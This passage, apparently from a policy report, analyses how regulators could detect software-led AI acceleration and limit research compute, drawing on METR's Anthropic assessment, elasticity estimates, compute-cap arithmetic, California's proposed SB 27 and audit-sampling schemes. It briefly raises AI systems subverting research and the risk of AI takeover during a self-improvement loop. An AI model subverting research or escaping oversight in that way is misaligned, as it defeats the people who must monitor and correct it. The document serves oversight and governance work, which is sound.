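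The choice of baseline can change the result just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the model for each token. The series involves no new inventions. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs still grows by about 63 percent a year, because transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about two times. If a law refers to "the annual rate of algorithmic progress" without naming a baseline, a company could truthfully report either 63 percent growth or none.

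### The figures a regulator would have to collect

A regulator could tell hardware gains from software gains much better than outsiders can, using three kinds of figures that a large developer already has or could produce with little effort.

The report would need to give the exact compute used in each large run, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately. It should also include the compute that went into synthetic data and any teacher models, because otherwise a distilled model's gains would look like software progress. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP was informative, but an upper limit can't show how much compute grew from one model to the next.

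It would also need the *loss at fixed compute*. Each year, the company would train a model with its new methods and last year's amount of compute, then compare the model's loss with the scaling curve for last year's methods. Davidson wants companies to publish this kind of data. The test text would have to stay the same and stay out of the training data, and loss would be measured per character instead of per token so that results stay comparable when the tokenizer changes. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, roughly 0.3 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Three smaller runs, at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, would add about $1.5 million and show whether the gains grow with scale.

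Loss would still not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. To measure those, the company could make the same comparison with a fixed set of tests. It would have to limit every model to the same number of output tokens, or a model could score higher simply by using more inference compute.

The regulator would also need to know how much compute the company uses for experiments, including compute for AI systems that do research. Suppose efficiency triples in each of two years, but the company triples its experiment compute only in the first year and holds it constant in the second. The comparison at fixed compute would give the same result for both years. But only the second year is clearly software-led acceleration, because the company made that progress with chips it already had. Chip controls might have slowed the first year's progress by limiting the growth in experiments.

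All these figures would come from the company, which could make its progress look slower by tuning the old methods unusually well, or faster by neglecting them. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the company to preserve each year's training code and data, and by choosing which of the smaller runs to repeat under supervision.

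## How much warning would software-led acceleration give?

Software-led acceleration could give regulators less warning than growth in chips, which they can see long in advance, because better software can run on machines already in place. To detect it early, regulators would have to rely on what companies tell them and on tests of whatever models they can access. Company figures help only if they arrive while there is still time to act.

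### What chips reveal in advance

The lead times that TSMC and others have given add up to years of notice.

| Physical sign | Who can notice it | Time before it adds computing power |
|---|---|---|
| New manufacturing process | Equipment makers, investors | 5 to 7 years |
| New chip factory | Planning authorities, anyone with satellite images | 3 to 5 years |
| New chip design | The designer and the manufacturer | A year or longer for the design alone |

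Data centres take less time to build than chip factories, but their owners still need permits and a grid connection, and the largest sites are easy to notice. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That could run about 760,000 H100s, which would perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly four days.

Sales figures also stay useful for a while. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, each quarter's sales exceed the last by about 26 percent, so an official using three-month-old figures would be off by about that much. But the official couldn't tell from sales or construction whether a company was moving chips from serving customers to research.

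### How fast software could improve

A data centre uses about the same amount of power whether its chips are running a failed experiment or a breakthrough. If progress came from software, outsiders would mostly see only the results, and how far behind they fell would depend on how quickly each advance sped up the next.

Once AI systems do all the research, a better algorithm lets a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same chips to look for the next improvement. But improvements get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much algorithmic efficiency rises each time the total research effort so far doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If it less than doubles, progress slows unless the developer adds chips.

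Suppose efficiency doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. On a fixed set of chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months, about a quarter of the doubling time when efficiency triples each year.

| *r* | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
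|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 months | 8.9 years |
| 1 | 2 months | 1.7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6 months | 8.7 months |
| 2 | 1.4 months | 6.6 months |

The condition is harder to meet if AI researchers duplicate one another's work. If research output grows only with the square root of their number, efficiency has to more than quadruple with each doubling of effort before progress speeds up.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60 percent chance that such a feedback loop would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means what chips and software together achieved in a year at recent rates, although in their scenario software alone produces it. Progress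 would be faster still if compute also kept growing.

Besides *r*, Davidson and Houlden had to guess how much research would speed up at first, how much AI researchers would hinder one another, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. In its essay on the three feedback loops, Forethought put the theoretical maximum pace of progress at about 100 times the recent one, with effective training compute doubling every day or so instead of every three months. At that speed, AI would advance as much between weekly reports as it recently did in almost two years.

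*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. New evidence from Anthropic has made Davidson much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. The evidence for the second stage is weaker. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running out of compute for experiments, but that limit could still appear later. Some new methods may also work only in training runs too large for a developer with a fixed number of chips. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but has raised the odds of a runaway loop only moderately.

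Reporting schedules would need to change well before progress reached the speeds in these forecasts. If a month brought as much progress as a year used to, three years' worth would occur between quarterly reports.

| Delay before officials learn of a change | Progress missed at twice the former pace | Progress missed at twelve times the former pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 5.5 months |
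| 3 months | 6 months | 3 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 12 years |

### How long Anthropic's acceleration took to become public

Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, and outsiders took about a year to establish this. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

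METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. If so, the acceleration was mostly software-led, and Anthropic had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace before the public got an outside estimate.

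There were earlier hints of acceleration. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times, and the Mythos model was unusually strong. Benjamin Todd considered both in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but doubted that AI's help to researchers was enough to explain Mythos. Revenue is a poor guide anyway, because a chip shortage can hold it down while research speeds up. Trend analysis is also slow. In its April study of public models, Epoch AI judged rival curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and that kind of test needs several new models to detect a change.

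Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

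The difference mattered because Anthropic has a safety threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

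METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks would bring about as much progress as seven months did previously.

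Outsiders still cannot check the central finding because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public figures allow other explanations. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analytical choices. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the public chart and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Hiring may have contributed, and some of the pattern could be noise. But even if the speed-up was only 1.5 times for most of 2026, as dprkay suspects, the public learned about it very late.

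### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company published the figure within weeks, much faster than any outside assessment. But only Anthropic holds the underlying data, and it used its own models to rate the work. If a person chooses the question and Claude does everything else, two reasonable raters could disagree about who led the work.

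Forecasts from such a series depend heavily on the curve fitted to it. If Claude's share was 1 percent in February, a straight line through that point and August's figure reaches half of all research in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's own extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

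The same rise in AI's share of the work also speeds up research more when the share is already high. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people spent all their time on the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 95 percent twenty times. A model's ratings of its own company's projects could easily fail to distinguish 90 percent from 95. At low shares the calculation probably understates the effect, because AI also speeds up work that people lead.

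The share of code written by AI is a less informative measure. Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90 percent in September, according to the company's share-offering documents. That share can't rise much further, even if automation of the rest of the research has barely begun.

The amount of code can keep growing, but it is only loosely related to progress. Anthropic reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. That estimate depends on how much research relies on code. If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output, but if it grows with the sixth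 root, output rises by only 41 percent. Progress also depends on the quality of the code, and METR reported in March that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a common coding benchmark.

Anthropic has also tested something closer to research judgement by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. An outside evaluator could repeat such a test every month, but would need the company's private research records.

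Surveying researchers is quick and cheap. In one Anthropic survey that Todd describes, one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. With a sample that small, one changed answer would move the result by nearly six percentage points. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to earlier research showing that people judge such effects badly.

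### Tests of research ability

Independent evaluators can test any model they can use, without relying on the developer's account of its research. The best-known measure from one such evaluator, METR, is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to do it, then estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months.

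By May 2026, the best model was near the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. A new evaluation typically took at least one to two weeks, and METR published results only once a model was public, sometimes long after testing began. It also did not evaluate some important models.

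METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. Longer tasks help only for a while. A 128-hour task takes one person more than three working weeks. If AI progress became twelve times as fast, the time horizon would double about every ten days, or twice before that person finished. Where METR has no reliable human times, it can use experts' estimates, which is quicker, but the accuracy of the measurement then depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

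Such tests can also make models look more useful than they are, because companies train models most easily on tasks that a computer can check, and choosing a research direction is not one of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are reassuring for now, because they suggest that people still supply much of the judgement. If METR's staff began to use evaluations that models had designed, this would be better evidence of research automation than another doubling on coding tasks.

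Public research contests offer another check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people and AI agents compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has sorted the improvements by whether people or AI agents made them, and has also examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. Anyone can follow these contests and records almost as they happen. But a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one, and companies have good reason to keep their best ideas out of a public contest.

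### The models that outsiders cannot test

Public tests measure the frontier only if companies release their best models soon after training them. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that there was one large jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models makes the faster trend much clearer and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate.

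The gap between internal and public models can be small when they have the same date. Two such internal models in METR's chart score about 1.65 points higher than their public counterparts, which dprkay calculates is three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. But a company could widen the gap by delaying a release, whether for safety testing or to keep the model for its own research. If it held a model back for six months while progress ran at twelve times the old pace, public tests would lag by what used to be six years of progress.

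AI companies can also get more from the same model than ordinary users can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that companies use their AI systems with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. Even a test on the day of release could therefore miss much of what the model was already doing for its developer's research.

The companies know the gap exactly, since they test models during training. They could confidentially give a government their best internal model's scores and the date they first used it for research. But they could choose test conditions that raise or lower the scores, so an evaluator would need to run some of the tests inside the company.

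### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and how well people oversee the work. Some need new experiments, but companies could calculate several from records they already keep.

| Metric | Who holds the data | How soon it could be ready | What could mislead |
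|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that runs AI researchers | Company computing staff | Days | Wasteful use of AI agents |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Finance department | After each quarter | Higher chip prices or a bigger cluster |
| Number of researchers | Company; outsiders can estimate it | Months | Layoffs, or hiring people to direct more AI |
| How researchers spend their time | Company, with tracking software | Days | Poorly chosen categories of work |
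| Actions AI may take without approval | Research and security teams | When the rules change | Written rules that staff ignore |

The waiting times and most of the possible errors here are rough judgements, not findings by Chan and colleagues. Compute's share of spending is probably the easiest figure to collect, but it can't be used to tell whether software or hardware is driving acceleration. A company that spends $5 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers spends 83 percent of the total on compute. If it doubles its compute spending, that share rises to 91 percent even if it automates nothing.

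The share of compute that runs AI researchers is more useful. If it rises steeply while the total number of chips stays the same, AI is probably taking over research work on existing machines. This share would be better measured in chips than in money spent on AI agents, because spending falls when models become cheaper to run. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that spending by the company's researchers at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 a day in August, double the level five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, so it could level off while automation continues.

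Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of compute metrics, the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. They suggest publishing industry-wide totals if individual companies' figures would reveal too much. But companies can withdraw voluntary access. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

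Governments would also have to decide in advance which measurements should prompt action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't clearly say how much automation is too much. Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace is specific, but the company chooses the baseline, makes the estimate and decides whether AI caused the change. A government could instead set several triggers, such as a doubling of the share of compute allocated to AI researchers or a large gap between internal and public models, and send in evaluators when any one is met.

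How often companies report should also depend on the pace of progress. Suppose a government wants to learn of a change before AI advances as much as it used to in six months. It would need a report every three months if AI were improving twice as fast as before, and every two weeks if twelve times as fast. At the higher speed, surveys, interviews and most outside tests would take too long, so officials would have to rely mainly on automatic records of how companies use their chips.

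## How far do limits on experiment and inference compute reach?

Software research uses chips to test new ideas and run the AI systems that propose them, even when a developer buys no new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. A government might still be able to limit software research by rationing the chips used to produce and test ideas, even if it can't ration the ideas themselves.

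### Many researchers, few experiments

How much a compute limit would slow research depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. A bigger team might design each test more carefully, drop bad ideas earlier and learn more from small models. But some ideas can be shown to work only in large tests, and hiring more researchers doesn't reduce the compute those tests need.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a standard production function:

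R = [aLᵖ + (1 − a)Kᵖ]^(1/p)

Here R is the speed of research, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is experiment compute, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight *a* is the importance of labour. The exponent *p* depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, through p = (σ − 1)/σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company minimising its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher.

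When the elasticity is below 1, *p* is negative, so Lᵖ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains, and research can't go faster than (1 − a)^(1/p) times K. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, *p* is −1 and the ceiling is 2 times today's speed. At an elasticity of 0.8, *p* is −0.25 and the ceiling is 16 times today's speed, while at 1 or above there is no ceiling.

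The last column of the table shows how much speed a company with 100 times today's research labour would lose if a government halved its experiment compute.

| Elasticity | Speed-up with 100 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour | Speed lost if experiment compute is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5.3× | 16× | 42% |
| 1 | 10× | No ceiling | 29% |
| 2.58 | 35× | No ceiling | 3% |

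At low elasticities, a limit on experiments is most effective when AI labour is abundant, because research speed is then almost proportional to experiment compute. At an elasticity of 2.58, the same limit would have almost no effect. Even among elasticities below 1, small differences could change the ceiling on research speed from double the current speed to sixteen times it.

Recent experience is only a weak test. Davidson noted that AI research has roughly doubled in speed without running out of compute for experiments. If the stock of chips had been fixed, that would count strongly against an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so its researchers probably had more chips to experiment with.

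### Why estimates of the elasticity conflict

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from companies' choices. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should buy much more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They collected data on wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

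The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute was 2.58, which means that companies can readily replace one with the other. The second estimate used the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, calculated by dividing each company's research compute by its training compute. The reasoning is that experiments have to grow with the models, because one that taught researchers something about GPT-2 may teach them little about GPT-4. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

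In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first, they seem to have been switching to compute because each operation was getting much cheaper relative to wages. But frontier models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. In the second version, companies were spending more and more on something whose price was rising, as people do when they have no substitute.

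The data are too weak to settle the matter. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest very different proportions, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

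Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption weakens the second version most. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year, so nobody can see how companies behave when that number changes. The second version's very close fit to the data is also partly automatic, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could set off runaway progress if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, they could do so only if new ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, in which case human researchers could eventually set it off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. Some later work doesn't settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI takes over research tasks from people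 but leaves out experiment compute.

The second version defines an experiment more realistically but uses worse data, so a government should plan for elasticities both above and below 1. It should also expect the bottleneck to change. If researchers can predict how a method will perform at full size from tests a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu hold that skill constant, but AI researchers who improved at it would get more out of the same experiment compute, and a limit on that compute would constrain them less.

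### What past discoveries needed

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used for discoveries that worked. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

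The table gives four examples. The times assume that an H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4×10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4×10²⁰ | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2×10²⁰ | 18 days |
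| ZeRO | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | Negligible | Needs many chips at once |

ZeRO's developers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, but so briefly that the total number of operations was negligible. A quarter of the innovations took similarly few operations. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

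Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and that about half would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. The hardware cap still allows many experiments, since eight H100s running for a year could repeat all those in the transformer paper about 2,500 times. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that countries under American export controls probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

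Several gaps in the data make caps look weaker than they are. Papers mostly describe experiments that worked, so the count misses failed attempts and the larger tests that later convinced companies to adopt a method. It also excludes closed companies' secret methods and everything after pretraining. But researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

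Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, the compute used also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But 1,000 H100s are less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a cap tight enough to prevent a typical innovation would shut down almost all of a large company's research.

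A milder cap would still limit how many ideas a company could test at once. If each project needed 1,000 chips, a company with a million research chips could run 1,000 projects in parallel, and one with 100,000 could run 100. Barnett's figures show whether somebody could have made a particular discovery under a cap, but not how long a company would have taken to find it among hundreds of failures. They are therefore compatible with a low elasticity, at which a cap slows research a lot without making any single discovery impossible.

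### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

Some methods take little compute to discover but bring substantial gains only in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance *compute-independent* if it brings similar gains at every scale, and *compute-dependent* if it brings little benefit, or even does harm, in small models but helps a lot in large ones. Based on published results, the paper classes FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the transformer (an estimated efficiency gain of 20 to 50 times) and the mixture-of-experts design (about 7 times) as compute-dependent.

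The researchers then trained small language models of two sizes with and without some of these methods. Together, the compute-independent methods made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and performed about as well as the older methods in the larger ones. This fits the classification, but even the larger models were too small for the compute-dependent methods to show a real benefit.

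Together with Barnett's figures, this suggests that limits on experiments and limits on training runs have different effects. The transformer's inventors did all their published experiments with compute that one H100 could supply in little more than a day, so a cap on experiments would hardly have delayed them, but a cap on large training runs would have removed most of the benefit of their discovery. A cap on experiments matters more for compute-dependent methods that look harmful in small tests, because a team limited to such tests might well have discarded these methods without ever seeing them work.

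Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but can't stop all of it, and that the biggest advances often depend on compute. A government that limited both experiments and training runs would therefore mostly leave developers with improvements like the 3.5-fold gain. A gain of that size is still more than a year of progress if efficiency triples annually.

### How many AI researchers a chip can run

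Limits on inference compute reduce the other input, research labour, once AI systems supply most of it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2×10¹¹ operations per token. If an H100 performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when running the model, a quarter of the rate assumed for training because the processor is often idle while data arrives from memory, it produces 500 tokens a second. If each AI researcher writes 50 tokens a second, faster than any person can type, one chip can run ten of them.

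A company with 1,000 chips set aside for running AI researchers could run 10,000 of them. Each would work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a full-time job. Together they would accomplish less than 40,000 people, because they would duplicate one another's work and would still do some tasks badly. A limit on total compute would still let the company run fewer of them faster, if its chips had enough memory bandwidth, which would help with work that has to happen one step at a time.

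*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways that software improvements weaken this limit. Greater *efficiency* gives more AI research from each chip. If the model needed a third as much compute to run, the same 1,000 chips would support 30,000 AI researchers instead of 10,000. If efficiency tripled every year, a government could offset the gain by cutting the limit to a third of its previous level each year. Greater *capability* reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A government would have no simple way to offset this, because even a fixed number of AI researchers would take over more of the work.

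A limit's reach also depends on the unit used to measure compute. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the number of AI agents the world's chips could run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Total AI computing power grew only about 2.6-fold in a year. An official who counted only operations would therefore have missed much of the growth in potential AI researchers. A limit on inference should give extra weight to chips with fast memory.

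Limiting experiments and AI researchers together avoids much of the dispute about elasticity. Suppose AI systems do nearly all of a company's research, and a government halves the chips available for both purposes. L and K then both halve, so R halves too, whatever the elasticity is. If AI researchers duplicate one another's work, so that the speed of progress grows only with the square root of research effort, the company slows by 29 percent, again at every elasticity. A limit on experiments alone could slow it by anywhere from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the elasticity, as the earlier table shows.

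### California's proposed cap

A bill proposed in California would limit research compute in roughly this combined way. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

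A California bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI, Require Monthly* (2026) reports that Senator Becker expects it to apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. The companies would publish monthly reports on their compute use, and independent evaluators would check them. The companies would also have to wait before using a new model to train others.

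The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap every quarter. It could also require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risks, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act to cap*. But it would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. If progress sped up as sharply as some forecasts suggest, that process could easily take too long.

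A cap on the share of compute used for research is weak because the permitted amount grows with the company. Suppose a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make its models more capable, and the state caps this at 20 percent. Research compute at first falls by a factor of 3.2. But if the company's total compute triples every year, research compute returns to its old level after 13 months. If the total quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, it takes 10 months.

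To hold research compute constant while the total triples each year, the office would have to cut the permitted share by about a quarter every three months, from 20 percent to 15, then to 12. Even then, the company would get more research from the same chips as its software became more efficient. A company could also raise its research allowance by buying old chips and using them to serve customers cheaply. A limit in chip-hours would remove that incentive and would not need repeated cuts as total compute grew. However, it would hit the largest companies hardest, and small ones could still use all their chips for research.

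In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill because he thinks the need is urgent, though he says that a year earlier the risk of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have been too great. He also lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its supporters. A commentator who writes as Roon likes other parts of the bill but worries about its fractional compute caps.

The cap would not bind Chinese companies or other developers outside the group of five. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue in response that slower American progress would slow China too, since its companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That argument is strongest if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying. If they make most of their own discoveries, the cap would shrink the American lead.

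The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional approach. A government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and at what level. It would wait until companies passed that level before pushing them to move resources to other work, such as serving customers or building new applications. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but it depends on noticing the danger in time.

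### Deciding what counts as research

Any such cap needs a way to sort millions of computing jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published three weeks before the bill appeared, describes a detailed scheme. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used and the person or AI agent that started it. For research jobs, the log would include the code and data. For models in use, it would normally include the conversations, unless a customer's agreement forbids the company to keep them.

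AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as *capabilities* work if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments, training, data preparation, and AI agents that help with any of these. It also includes customers' conversations if the company later trains on them, because otherwise the company could produce training data and label it customer service. Finally, the company would convert all its chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

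Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. They also expect companies to exploit the gaps. A company could do research on outside computers that its logs don't cover, or classify capabilities work as something else. Staff wouldn't need to lie explicitly, because under pressure to meet a cap they would tend to settle borderline cases in the company's favour.

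Auditors could catch some of this by sampling. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10 percent of the compute in that category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If the figure were 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent, but four samples over eight weeks would raise it to 91 percent. These odds assume that auditors recognise mislabelled projects and that the logs are complete. Checks on the chips themselves might help to show whether the logs are complete.

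Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If research were capped at 20 percent of a company's total compute, an error of 6 percent of the total could still let the company use 26 percent, nearly a third more than allowed.

On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since cutting research from 64 to 15 percent is a 4.3-fold reduction, which a company whose compute quadruples annually would make up in about a year. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

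### The cost to safety research

Safety research would gain compute under some definitions and lose it under others. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company before and after a cap, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. Research that does not make models more capable rises from 4 to 11 percent, as do misuse-monitoring systems. A project on detecting deception in an existing model, for instance, could have nearly three times as many chips.

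But a lot of safety work also makes models more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks and improves the product. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, such a project counts as capabilities work and has to compete for the compute left under the cap. If the project kept its share of a budget that fell from 64 to 19 percent, it would lose 70 percent of its compute.

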